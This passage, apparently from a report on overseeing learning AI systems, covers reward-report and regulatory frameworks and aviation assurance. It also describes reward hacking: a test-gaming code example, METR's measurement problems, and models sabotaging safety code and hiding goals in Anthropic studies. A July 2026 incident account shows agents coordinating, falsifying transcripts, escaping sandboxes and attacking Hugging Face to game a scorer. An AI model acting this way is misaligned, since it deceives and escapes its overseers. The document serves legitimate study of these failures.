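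| Evaluation validity | Some expert testers disagreed with the trial | Moderate: records the conflict |
| Change log | OpenAI published few details of the changes | Mainly useful after release |

A Reward Report would have shown both the new reward and the lack of a sycophancy test, so a reviewer could have asked before release whether the reward made the model more sycophantic. But OpenAI released the update even though it already knew about sycophancy and had heard its testers' doubts, and a Reward Report doesn't give anyone the authority to prevent a release. Preventing it would require a rule such as "no release if the new model agrees with more false claims than the old one", and a named person who can enforce it.

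The relevant fields are also easy to see in hindsight. A real report on the update would have covered many small changes, most of which would have looked harmless. Without a test of the combined model, whoever wrote the report might well have said that users liked the result.

There is little evidence that others have adopted Reward Reports. Gilbert and colleagues published a template, an online repository for community contributions and four worked examples, but they wrote the BlenderBot 3 report themselves. OpenAI's accounts don't mention Reward Reports, though the release notes it promised, with known limitations, would serve some of the same purpose. In their earlier policy paper, Gilbert and colleagues hoped that courts and regulators would use the reports as "design receipts", for instance to decide whether a company could have foreseen a harm. That would require companies to publish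 the reports or courts to demand them.

### Rules for planned changes

Medical device regulators have faced a similar problem for longer. If every software change needs a new approval, manufacturers may leave known faults in place. Since December 2022, US law has let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again.

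In guidance for AI-enabled devices, finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, the FDA asks for a plan with three parts: a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Suppose a company plans to retrain an X-ray program on images from new scanners and promises to release the new version only if it still detects at least 90% of pneumonia cases. Under the plan, the company could release a version that detects 92% but not one that detects 88%. A version that also diagnoses broken ribs would need a new application because it would change what the device is for.

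The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach for high-risk systems, such as many of those used in hiring or credit decisions. Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) after a substantial modification. For systems that keep learning in use, changes the provider specified at the first assessment don't count as substantial. Article 15 also requires these systems to be designed to remove or reduce the risk that biased outputs influence their future inputs.

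| | FDA plans | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Medical devices | High-risk AI systems |
| Who checks the planned changes | The FDA | Often the provider, sometimes an outside body |
| Specific duty on feedback loops | No, though the plan covers retraining data | Yes, in Article 15 |
| Applies | Since December 2022 | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

The two European dates are later than the Act first set because an amending law postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to systems used in listed areas such as hiring, and the later one to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

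Neither set of rules would ordinarily have applied to the April update, since ChatGPT as a general assistant is neither a medical device nor automatically a high-risk system. The FDA's approach is the more useful model for voluntary review because it requires developers to set a test and a threshold in advance. OpenAI could have planned for routine retraining within fixed limits on sycophancy. Adding a new source of reward would have fallen outside that plan and triggered a fuller review. This approach could still miss failures that nobody had thought to measure.

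### The price of waiting

Delaying updates can harm users, because most updates presumably help them and some fix dangerous faults. Suppose one update in five is bad, a review takes a week and catches half of the bad ones, and without review the company withdraws a bad update after four days. Averaged over all updates, the review then deprives users of 5.6 days of a good update and spares them 0.4 days of a bad one. It is worthwhile only if a day with a bad update does at least 14 times as much harm as a day with a good update does good.

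That could be true if replies encourage people to stop eating, but probably not if they are just irritating. An automated sycophancy test might take only a day, which would reduce the ratio from 14 to 2. Releasing an update to 1% of users first would also limit the harm while staff read conversations, though it wouldn't help if they looked only at ratings. Emergency fixes and returns to an earlier version should be exempt from the wait.

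Review is easier to justify when a failure is hard to notice. The April update was so flattering that OpenAI saw the problem within a weekend, but a model that manipulates 2% of its users might stay in service for four months. In that case, even a week-long review that catches only a tenth of such updates would be worthwhile if a day with a bad update does at least 2.3 times as much harm as a day with a good update does good.

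## Language models that cheat their graders

One attraction of training language models on tasks that a computer can grade is that a model can't raise its score through flattery. The model attempts each task many times, the grader scores every attempt, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives software tests as an example of such a grader. But a test covers only what its author thought to check, so a model can learn to pass it without doing the work. This is a form of *reward hacking*, which means earning high reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

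### A wrong program with full marks

Suppose the task is to write a function that recognises leap years, and the grader tries it on 2023, 2024 and 2025. A correct program needs the rules about dividing by 4, 100 and 400. This one gets full marks too:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year == 2024
```

The program will be wrong about 2028, but it earns the same reward as a correct one. The developer can catch this trick by testing years the model hasn't seen. That may not be enough if the model works as an *agent*, which runs commands on a computer by itself. An agent might find the hidden years or edit the file that records the result, and then adding more years won't help.

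Training can turn a rare trick into a habit. Suppose the model cheats in 1% of its attempts at first, cheating always passes, and honest attempts pass 20% of the time. Let $q_k$ be the share of attempts that cheat after $k$ rounds of training. If each round makes cheating and honest attempts more common in proportion to their pass rates, $r_c$ and $r_h$, then

$$\frac{q_k}{1-q_k} = \frac{q_0}{1-q_0}\left(\frac{r_c}{r_h}\right)^k$$

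The odds of cheating grow fivefold each round, so the model cheats in 56% of attempts after three rounds and 97% after five. If honest attempts passed 90% of the time, the model would still be cheating in under 2% of attempts after five rounds. The formula leaves out the fact that real training also improves honest attempts, but it shows why hard tasks are more dangerous. On an impossible task, honest attempts never pass, so training can reward only cheating.

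### One model, three time horizons

Cheating also distorts measurements of what a model can do. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had this problem in June with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the time horizon is not how long the model can keep running.

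To find the horizon $h$, METR fits a curve to the model's results on tasks of different lengths $t$. The curve can be written as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 8 hours and $\beta = 1$, the model succeeds on 67% of 4-hour tasks, 50% of 8-hour tasks and 33% of 16-hour tasks.

METR counts it as cheating when a model raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for instance, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Its detected cheating rate was higher than that of any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. The estimated horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

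| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It succeeds on 6 without cheating, cheats on 10 and fails 4. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 60% if we discard the attempts where it cheated. The same attempts therefore probably put the horizon below 16 hours under the first rule and above it under the other two.

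The usual rule suits a buyer who wants to know how often the model delivers the work as asked. It may understate ability, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Discarding the attempts assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the rest, which overstates its ability if it mostly cheats when it is stuck. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The 270-hour figure is an extrapolation, since the tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

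METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It instead based its conclusion that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. METR had access to the model's raw *chain of thought*, the text it writes while working towards an answer. OpenAI had the right to review the published evaluation. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

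METR took some comfort in how easy the cheating was to see, because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. By the same reasoning, a future model that seemed to cheat less might worry METR more. Suppose one model cheats on 10% of tasks and monitoring catches 90% of the cases, so the detected rate is 9%. If the detected rate for the next model is 2%, we can't tell from that rate alone whether the model cheats on 2.2% of tasks and monitoring still catches 90% of the cases, or it still cheats on 10% and monitoring now catches only 20%.

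### From cheating to sabotage

A coding model that games its tests might be merely annoying. In November 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic reported something more serious in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues). Their experiment had three steps:

1. They took a pretrained language model and gave it information about some reward hacks, either by training it further on invented documents or through its prompt.
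2. They trained it with reinforcement learning on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own model training, picking tasks on which those hacks worked.
3. They tested it for other kinds of misbehaviour, which they had not trained it to show.

The model learned to cheat, as expected. At the same point in training, its scores on all the tests of other misbehaviour got sharply worse. In one test, the model worked on code for a safety research project, and in 12% of runs it tried to sabotage the code in ways that would make cheating harder to detect. When the researchers asked about its goals, in about half of its responses it stated a harmful goal in its private reasoning and planned to give a friendly answer.

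After ordinary safety training on chat conversations, the model behaved well in chats but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. An auditor who tested it only in conversation would have passed it.

Three remedies worked better: preventing the cheating, using more varied situations in safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. With the third, called *inoculation prompting*, the model cheated in over 99% of attempts, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The researchers think this is because cheating is associated with other bad conduct in human writing, so a model that learns to cheat against instructions also picks up some of the rest. Permission weakens that association, but it doesn't stop the cheating, so a developer still has to fix the grader.

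The tasks came from real training, so the study is better evidence than a toy problem would be. But the researchers picked tasks with known flaws and told the model about the hacks, which probably made cheating far more common than in a normal training run, although internet training data also includes descriptions of reward hacking. I think the study is good evidence that learned cheating can spread into other behaviour, but weak evidence about how often it does.

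### An audit of a planted objective

Anthropic had already tested whether auditors could find a hidden flaw that training had put into a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) planted the flaw themselves, so they knew what the auditors should find.

The researchers first trained a model on invented documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models. One document claimed that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit most of these biases, and it began to exploit the rest too, although only the documents had covered them. This suggests that it had learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models, not just a set of separate habits. Finally, they trained it not to reveal this aim when asked.

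Four teams that didn't know about the objective then investigated the model:

| Teams | Access | Found the objective? |
|---|---|---|
| Three | Model weights and training data | Yes, all three |
| One | Queries to the model only | No |

The successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing answers, and used *sparse autoencoders*, which split a model's internal activity into parts that people can try to interpret. The result fits Casper and colleagues' case for deeper access, but it is weak evidence because there were only four teams. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there would be a one in four chance that it was the team with the least access. The three successful teams all had both the weights and the training data, so we can't tell which helped more. The data may explain much of their success, since it contained documents describing the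 biases that the model exploited.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) repeats the exercise on a larger scale, with an AI agent as the auditor. It has 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. None of the models discloses its behaviour when asked directly. The researchers gave the agent different sets of tools and compared how often it identified the behaviour.

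The agent did best with black-box tools, especially ones that used another model to write many varied prompts. Tools for reading a model's internals sometimes helped, but several tools that worked well on their own helped the agent little. This qualifies the result of the earlier game without contradicting it. Access to internals is useful only to an auditor who can interpret them, and a human team may be better at that than an agent.

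### Planted flaws and natural ones

Planting flaws in a model lets us count how many the auditors find. We can't do this for an ordinary model, because nobody has a full list of its flaws. But the count may not predict how well auditors would do on an ordinary model. In AuditBench, behaviours planted through invented documents were easier to find than those planted through examples of the behaviour, and extra training against confessing made behaviours harder to find. If the way a flaw gets into a model matters this much, a flaw learned from a faulty grader could be easier or harder to find than any of these.

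A natural flaw may also have no document that describes it, and the evidence would then be spread over millions of attempts, some of which the grader wrongly scored highly. A planted behaviour is usually a single thing that its makers can describe in a sentence, whereas a real model may have many weak tendencies that appear only in some situations. Because every AuditBench model has something to find, the benchmark can't measure how often an auditor would report a flaw in a sound model.

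Some natural flaws have been easy to find. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests showed more deception than in the previous model. The model also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to an interview that thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Like the cheating METR saw, this was fairly open misbehaviour, so we can learn little from it about flaws that training has taught a model to hide, the kind that hidden-objective audits imitate.

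### The July 2026 break-in

In July 2026, a group of AI agents broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in happened while OpenAI was testing the agents on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see what the models could do without them. The agents were supposed to work in sealed environments, without access to each other or the internet.

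Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the best outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both nonprofits that study AI risk. On 8 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents running on several models, and mistakenly gave some of them impossible tasks. Those agents began looking for ways to cheat, and one of them set up a message board in a software service that the agents shared. Over the next five days, roughly 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

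Unlike the pricing programs described earlier, which kept prices high without communicating, these agents divided up the work in writing. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that traced back to it (30%, with a 95% interval of about 17% to 48%). Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the group.

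The apparent motive was to get a passing score. Within hours, agents had found how to produce the answers to their tasks without doing the work. But they had also read a paper about the test, and they assumed in their reasoning that the scorer would read each agent's record and reject any answer obtained by cheating. So they looked for ways to deceive the scorer or falsify the records. This led to the attack, which seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never implemented the check, so the agents would have passed by simply submitting the answers.

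OpenAI's own technical report gives a slightly different motive, saying the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to their tasks, among other useful material. Wijk and colleagues, who examined the motive in more detail, think stealing answers was not the main aim. On either account, the agents were trying to get a better score, and many joined the attack even though they acknowledged in their reasoning that it was outside their task.

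### Two months of warnings

OpenAI's report shows that similar behaviour had begun in training two months earlier. On 8 May, an agent got a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not open, and it tried at length to get around the block. On 12 May, another agent left a note in the shared software service asking other agents for a missing file, and more notes followed. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed some of this activity at about that time.

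On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a run of ExploitGym in which agents were using the service to communicate. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the service had crashed, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI took it offline, repaired it, and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The leaders handling incidents did not yet understand how significant the agents' messages were. On 8 July, agents found a new way to exchange messages.

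The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July, and linked it to the break-in a day later. It had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its best models and on its largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. Test scores could not have made up for this limited monitoring, because a pass obtained by cheating looks the same as an honest one.

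According to OpenAI's report, an internal research model carried out most of the attack, and OpenAI had trained it while the first message board and the unplanned internet access were available. If agents that used them completed more tasks in training, the reward would have encouraged agents to keep using them. This explanation is plausible, but proving it would require training records that show which attempts used the board and what reward they got. The Decoder reports that METR now wants independent investigators to be able to trace misbehaviour back to particular training runs.

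### What the outside investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues had unusually good access for outsiders. OpenAI invited them for two days, then extended the invitation to six. They received the messages from the board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

Their access still left several gaps:

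- OpenAI set the scope, which excluded the earlier incidents in training, the attack on OpenAI's own systems and OpenAI's response. For the events of May, the public therefore has only the company's account.
- The transcripts covered only agents that had used the message board. Nobody could compare them with the much larger number that hadn't, to see what made an agent join.
- Agents had managed to falsify small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined.
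- OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators say that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

The volume of material may be the hardest of these problems to solve. There were more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read in six days, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. More time would allow more checking by hand, but that would not be enough if incidents grow as fast as the number of agents companies run.

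### Safety cases for training runs

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a safety case usually addresses whether a system is safe enough to deploy. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents much earlier, before continuing any reinforcement learning run for their most advanced models.

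*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) already covered development as well as deployment, but the incidents of 2026 made the reason for covering development much clearer. An agent in training acts on real computers, so it can do harm long before anyone decides whether to release it. If the grader rewards cheating for weeks, a test of the finished model comes too late to prevent the habit and may not detect it.

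Many of OpenAI's guidelines respond fairly directly to what had happened in the summer:

| Proposed safeguard | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Check training tasks for flaws, using both AI agents and people | Agents looked for cheats when tasks were impossible |
| Attack the sealed environment, and every service a model can reach, to find gaps first | A shared service became a message board and a way out |
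| Store transcripts where nobody can alter them | Agents falsified parts of some transcripts |
| Pause a run automatically if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time | Staff answered the June alert and let the run continue |
| Let each of several senior managers veto a run | Leaders didn't understand the significance of the messages |

The first three come from The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, and the last two from IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report. The automatic pause would not have helped in June, because staff did respond to the alert but made the wrong decision. The veto is a real improvement on how OpenAI handled the April 2025 ChatGPT update, which it released despite testers' doubts. The managers who run the training would also answer for its safety in their performance reviews. But all of them work for the company and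 would weigh the risk against the harm of a delay.

OpenAI also wants to keep automated graders from seeing a model's chain of thought. If a grader penalized every admission of cheating, the model might learn to cheat without writing it down, which would remove one of the best sources of evidence for monitoring.

The proposed guidelines cover only reinforcement learning runs, which is a surprising gap because the July break-in happened during a test. A safety case for training might have caught the problem in May, when the agents were in training, and prevented what followed. But it would not have had to cover how OpenAI ran ExploitGym. OpenAI seems to have closed this gap since. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before public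 release. It also advised training the most advanced models without live internet access.

Such a safety case is only as convincing as its evidence, which is hard to get. Suppose reviewers check 500 randomly chosen training tasks and find none that a model could cheat on. They can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.6% of all the tasks have such a flaw. In a set of 100,000 tasks, that still allows for almost 600 flawed ones, and training will reward any cheat that the model finds in them. The estimate also holds only if the reviewers would recognise any flaw in the tasks they checked, but the agents in July found several that OpenAI's staff had missed. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

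Later in the year, OpenAI's leaders extended the idea to the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports their proposal that companies should prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass an agreed level of ability. They favour setting the levels by a model's perplexity on text, together with other tests. A model can't improve its perplexity score by tampering with a task, so this avoids the problem METR had. But OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published.

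Outside assessors have now begun to examine training itself. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four of them, including Apollo Research, which will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo will first test the claim that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, according to the announcements that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. To do this, it will see training data, model versions saved at different points in training, and records of how OpenAI intervened. This is much closer to an audit for flaws that arise naturally in training than any game in which auditors look for planted flaws.

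Mother Jones notes that the terms let OpenAI withhold information for security or intellectual property reasons and choose which staff Apollo may speak to. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the removal affects its conclusions, and must list the questions it could not assess.

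## Aviation approval for supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning

OpenAI doubts that safety cases for training can yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft. But engineers developed aviation's methods for handwritten software, and they don't transfer easily to software that learns. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been adapting these methods in a series of concept papers. Its Concept Paper Issue 02, published in March 2024, covers supervised learning for some functions, unsupervised learning for fewer, and reinforcement learning (RL) for none. The paper is non-binding guidance for companies seeking approval.

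### Tracing software to requirements

Suppose an aircraft needs a warning when it descends below 500 feet with its wheels up. Engineers write this as a requirement and break it into smaller ones, such as reading the altitude ten times a second and sounding the alarm within one second. They write code for each requirement and test it. An inspector can trace any line of code to the requirement it serves. Aviation engineers call this approach *development assurance*.

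We can also write a requirement for a neural network, for example that it must locate the runway in a camera image to within five metres. But we can't break this down into requirements for individual weights, since no weight has a separate function. In a September 2026 overview for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA acknowledged that it may be difficult to describe learned behaviour fully by breaking requirements down in the usual way.

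EASA therefore adds *learning assurance*. The applicant must show, with adequate confidence, that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model meets its requirements. The model must also perform well on new data (generalisation) and keep working under disturbances such as sensor noise (robustness).

### Operating conditions, data and the W-shaped process

The applicant first declares an *operational domain*, the conditions in which the whole system should work. For a runway detector, this might be daytime approaches with at least 5 km of visibility. The applicant then defines a more detailed *operational design domain* for the model itself, with limits on conditions such as the height of the sun, the angle of the camera and rain on the lens. These limits may depend on each other, so rain might be acceptable only when the sun isn't low.

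The training and test data have to represent all of these conditions, which is difficult. Dividing six conditions into five bands each gives 15,625 combinations. A collection of 100,000 images averages 6.4 per combination, and many combinations will have none because most flights take place in ordinary weather.

*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) proposes a way to derive a system's operational domain from recorded data and monitor whether the system stays inside it. Recorded data can't show whether a missing condition is dangerous or hasn't come up yet, so an engineer still has to decide what to do about the gaps.

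Ordinary aviation development follows a V shape. Engineers work down one side from system requirements to code, then up the other side, testing at each level. For machine learning, EASA and the company Daedalean extended the V to a W, which EASA's *CoDANN II* (2021) shows in a diagram. In outline, the steps are:

1. Write requirements for the system and for the part that will learn.
2. Collect and prepare the data.
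3. Train the model and verify the result.
4. Convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer and verify it again.
5. Have the data and learning checked independently, then test the model and the whole system against their requirements.

The model needs a second verification because conversion can change it, for instance by rounding its weights to suit a smaller processor. If the detector reports a runway when its score is at least 0.5, and rounding lowers a score from 0.502 to 0.498, the detector will miss the runway.

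### Levels of authority and levels of criticality

EASA uses two scales that are easy to confuse. Its AI levels describe how authority is divided between the system and a person:

- At Level 1, the system helps a person who makes the decisions and carries them out.
- At Level 2, the system can choose and carry out actions, but a person oversees everything and can override it.
- At Level 3, the system acts with remote monitoring by a person or with no human involvement.

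Criticality depends on how bad a failure could be. The two scales are separate, so a Level 1 assistant can be highly critical if the pilot has only five seconds to follow its advice. For software on aircraft, the initial limits in Issue 02 are roughly as follows:

| Criticality | Worst effect of a failure | Supervised | Unsupervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | No | No | Not covered |
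| B | Hazardous | No | No | Not covered |
| C | Major | Yes | No | Not covered |
| D | Minor | Yes | Yes | Not covered |

These limits apply to Levels 1 and 2, since Issue 02 doesn't cover Level 3. It also covers only models that stay frozen after approval, which rules out systems that keep learning in use.

EASA says it excludes supervised models from levels A and B because it has little experience of how its guidance works in operation, and because there is no accepted way yet to meet some of the hardest objectives at those levels. It considers the methods for unsupervised learning even less mature, and gives the generalisation bounds in Objective LM-04 as an example.

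### What a generalisation bound shows

A generalisation bound limits how far a model's error in use can differ from its measured error. In a simple version, engineers choose from $K$ candidate models and measure them on $n$ independent cases. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every candidate satisfies

$$|\text{true error} - \text{measured error}| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 10,000 cases, one candidate and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 1.4 percentage points. If the team compares 1,000 candidates on the same cases and keeps the best, the bound rises to 2.3 points, because that candidate may have scored well by chance.

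Suppose the team instead uses the 10,000 cases for training, and the network has a million weights that can each take two values. Training can then pick any of $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ models, and the bound is 589 percentage points. An error rate can't exceed 100%, so this bound is useless. Tighter bounds exist for neural networks, but a large separate test set remains the simplest way to get a useful one. The test cases also have to come from the same conditions as real use, which is one reason EASA wants the operating domain declared first.

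For unsupervised learning, we could bound, for example, the average distance from each case to the centre of its group. But a program that groups engine vibrations could keep that distance small on new engines and still put vibrations from worn bearings in the same group as those from healthy ones. Without a correct grouping to compare against, a bound on the distance doesn't limit the number of dangerous mistakes.

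Each run of an RL policy can be given a kind of label, such as whether it ended in a collision. However, the steps within a run depend on each other, like the frames of a video, so each run counts as only one independent case.

### Proposed rules since 2024

On 10 November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. It responds to the EU's AI Act and builds on Issue 02. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2, and leaves reinforcement learning and generative AI for later.

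A second proposal is due to apply this general framework to individual areas of aviation. In September, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that EASA was moving towards such domain-specific requirements.

On 3 June 2026, EASA published Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which would extend the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems based on explicit rules and knowledge) and Level 3 applications (EASA, 2026). EASA invited comments until 12 August. The change from Issue 02 is significant, but Proposed Issue 03 is only draft guidance, so a company with an RL system doesn't yet have a settled route to approval.

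### A safety case for a delivery vehicle

Researchers have already tried to work out what evidence an RL system would need. The University of York had developed a method called AMLAS for building safety cases for machine-learning components, mainly supervised ones. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapted it to RL under the name AMLAS-RL. The method has six stages:

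1. Identify the hazards and set safety requirements for the RL component.
2. Translate these into requirements that the RL engineers can use.
3. Decide what data the agent needs, and write plans for training, internal testing and verification.
4. Design the reward, train the agent and run the internal tests.
5. Have a separate team verify the trained policy.
6. Put the policy into the complete system, test realistic scenarios and log any faulty behaviour.

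Each stage adds an argument and its evidence to the safety case. If a requirement isn't met, the team returns to an earlier stage.

Stage 3 changes the most. A supervised project can produce fixed datasets for training and testing, but an RL agent generates its own data by acting. The plans therefore specify which simulator to use, where runs start, when they end and what to record. The developers don't see the verification plan, for the same reason that a supervised model doesn't train on its test set.

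*Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process* (Senczyszyn, 2025) outlines a similar American process, which makes the reward and cost functions part of a separate step before training. AMLAS-RL leaves the reward until stage 4, but Imrie and colleagues acknowledge that this may need to change, because the reward influences which situations the agent explores and therefore which data it gets.

They demonstrated AMLAS-RL on a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. Its three requirements are:

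- It reaches the goal before its energy runs out on at least 60% of missions.
- It spends no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones.
- It hits the obstacle on no more than 10% of missions.

The vehicle received a reward for moving closer to the goal and penalties of 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. A collision therefore carried the same penalty as 100 steps in unsafe zones, and the reward did not include the 20-step limit.

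| Test | Runs | Reached goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' test | 1,000 | 60.2% | 15.94 | 7.56% |
| Verification, random starts | 500 | 60.8% | 15.51 | 5.4% |
| Verification, starts near the obstacle | 250 | 57.6% | 23.48 | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the developers' test and the random verification test, but failed the first two requirements when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues concluded that the team should return to stage 3. This is a good result for the method, because the overall averages did not show this weakness in a predictable situation.

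However, the small number of runs makes the passes less convincing. The 95% interval for 60.8% of 500 runs is about 56.5% to 65.1%, so the true rate could easily be below 60%. If the measured rate stayed at 60.8%, the team would need about 10,000 runs to show with 95% confidence that the true rate was above 60%. The 57.6% rate near the obstacle is also uncertain, with an interval of about 51% to 64%.

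The limit of 20 steps in unsafe zones applies to each mission, but the table gives only averages. If the vehicle spent 31 steps in unsafe zones on half its missions and none on the rest, the average would be 15.5, even though half the missions would break the limit. The table should have included the share of missions that exceeded 20 steps.

### How many runs without a failure?

The vehicle's requirements allow many failures. Showing that failures are rare takes far more testing. If each run independently fails with probability $p$, the chance of $n$ runs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a failure rate of $p$ or higher with 95% confidence, we need this chance to be at most 5%, so

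$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

| Failure rate to rule out | Runs needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| One in a billion | About 3 billion |

A single failure raises the number of test runs needed to show a failure rate below 0.1% to about 4,740. Retraining the policy resets the count to zero unless the team can show that the old results still apply.

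The usual target for catastrophic failures on a large airliner is less than one per billion flight hours. To demonstrate this, one aircraft would have to fly nonstop for about 340,000 years. This is largely why aviation relies on development assurance for software instead of measuring its failure rate.

A simulator can make the number of hours manageable. If a company runs 10,000 copies at 100 times normal speed, it simulates a million flight hours every hour and finishes 3 billion in about four months. The question is then whether we can learn anything about real flights from those simulated hours.

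### Differences between simulator and reality

Suppose one real flight in a million meets a form of icing that the simulator leaves out, and the policy fails in half of those cases. The icing alone would cause one failure in every two million flights. With one-hour flights, that is 500 times the target rate, and the company could simulate 3 billion hours without seeing this failure. A search for likely accidents, such as adaptive stress testing, can find simulated failures faster, but it can't find failures caused by conditions the simulator leaves out.

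Simulator flaws matter more in RL because training favours any behaviour that raises the reward, including behaviour that works only in the simulator. If simulated wheels never slip, for example, a policy may learn to take sharp corners at full speed. Engineers can vary the grip during training, but this protects only against the variations they thought of.

AMLAS-RL applies four of AMLAS's data requirements to the simulator:

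- *Relevance*: the simulated inputs match what the deployed system will receive.
- *Accuracy*: the simulator reproduces real motion.
- *Completeness*: it covers the operating environment.
- *Balance*: the training plan makes the agent explore enough, and revisit situations where necessary.

Engineers can check a simulator's accuracy by sending the same commands to the simulated and the real vehicle and comparing their paths. They will have plenty of recordings of ordinary driving but few of near-collisions, where accuracy matters most. Imrie and colleagues can say that their simulator captures the vehicle and its environment perfectly only because the vehicle has no physical counterpart. They plan to repeat the work with a real robot, which will be a much better test of the method.

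### Overriding unsafe actions

A *shield* is a separate program that replaces a policy's action when that action looks unsafe. Imrie and colleagues suggest one as a possible remedy if their vehicle crashes or enters unsafe zones during integration tests.

Suppose a vehicle travels at speed $v$, brakes at rate $a$ and takes time $t$ to react. It needs this distance to stop:

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

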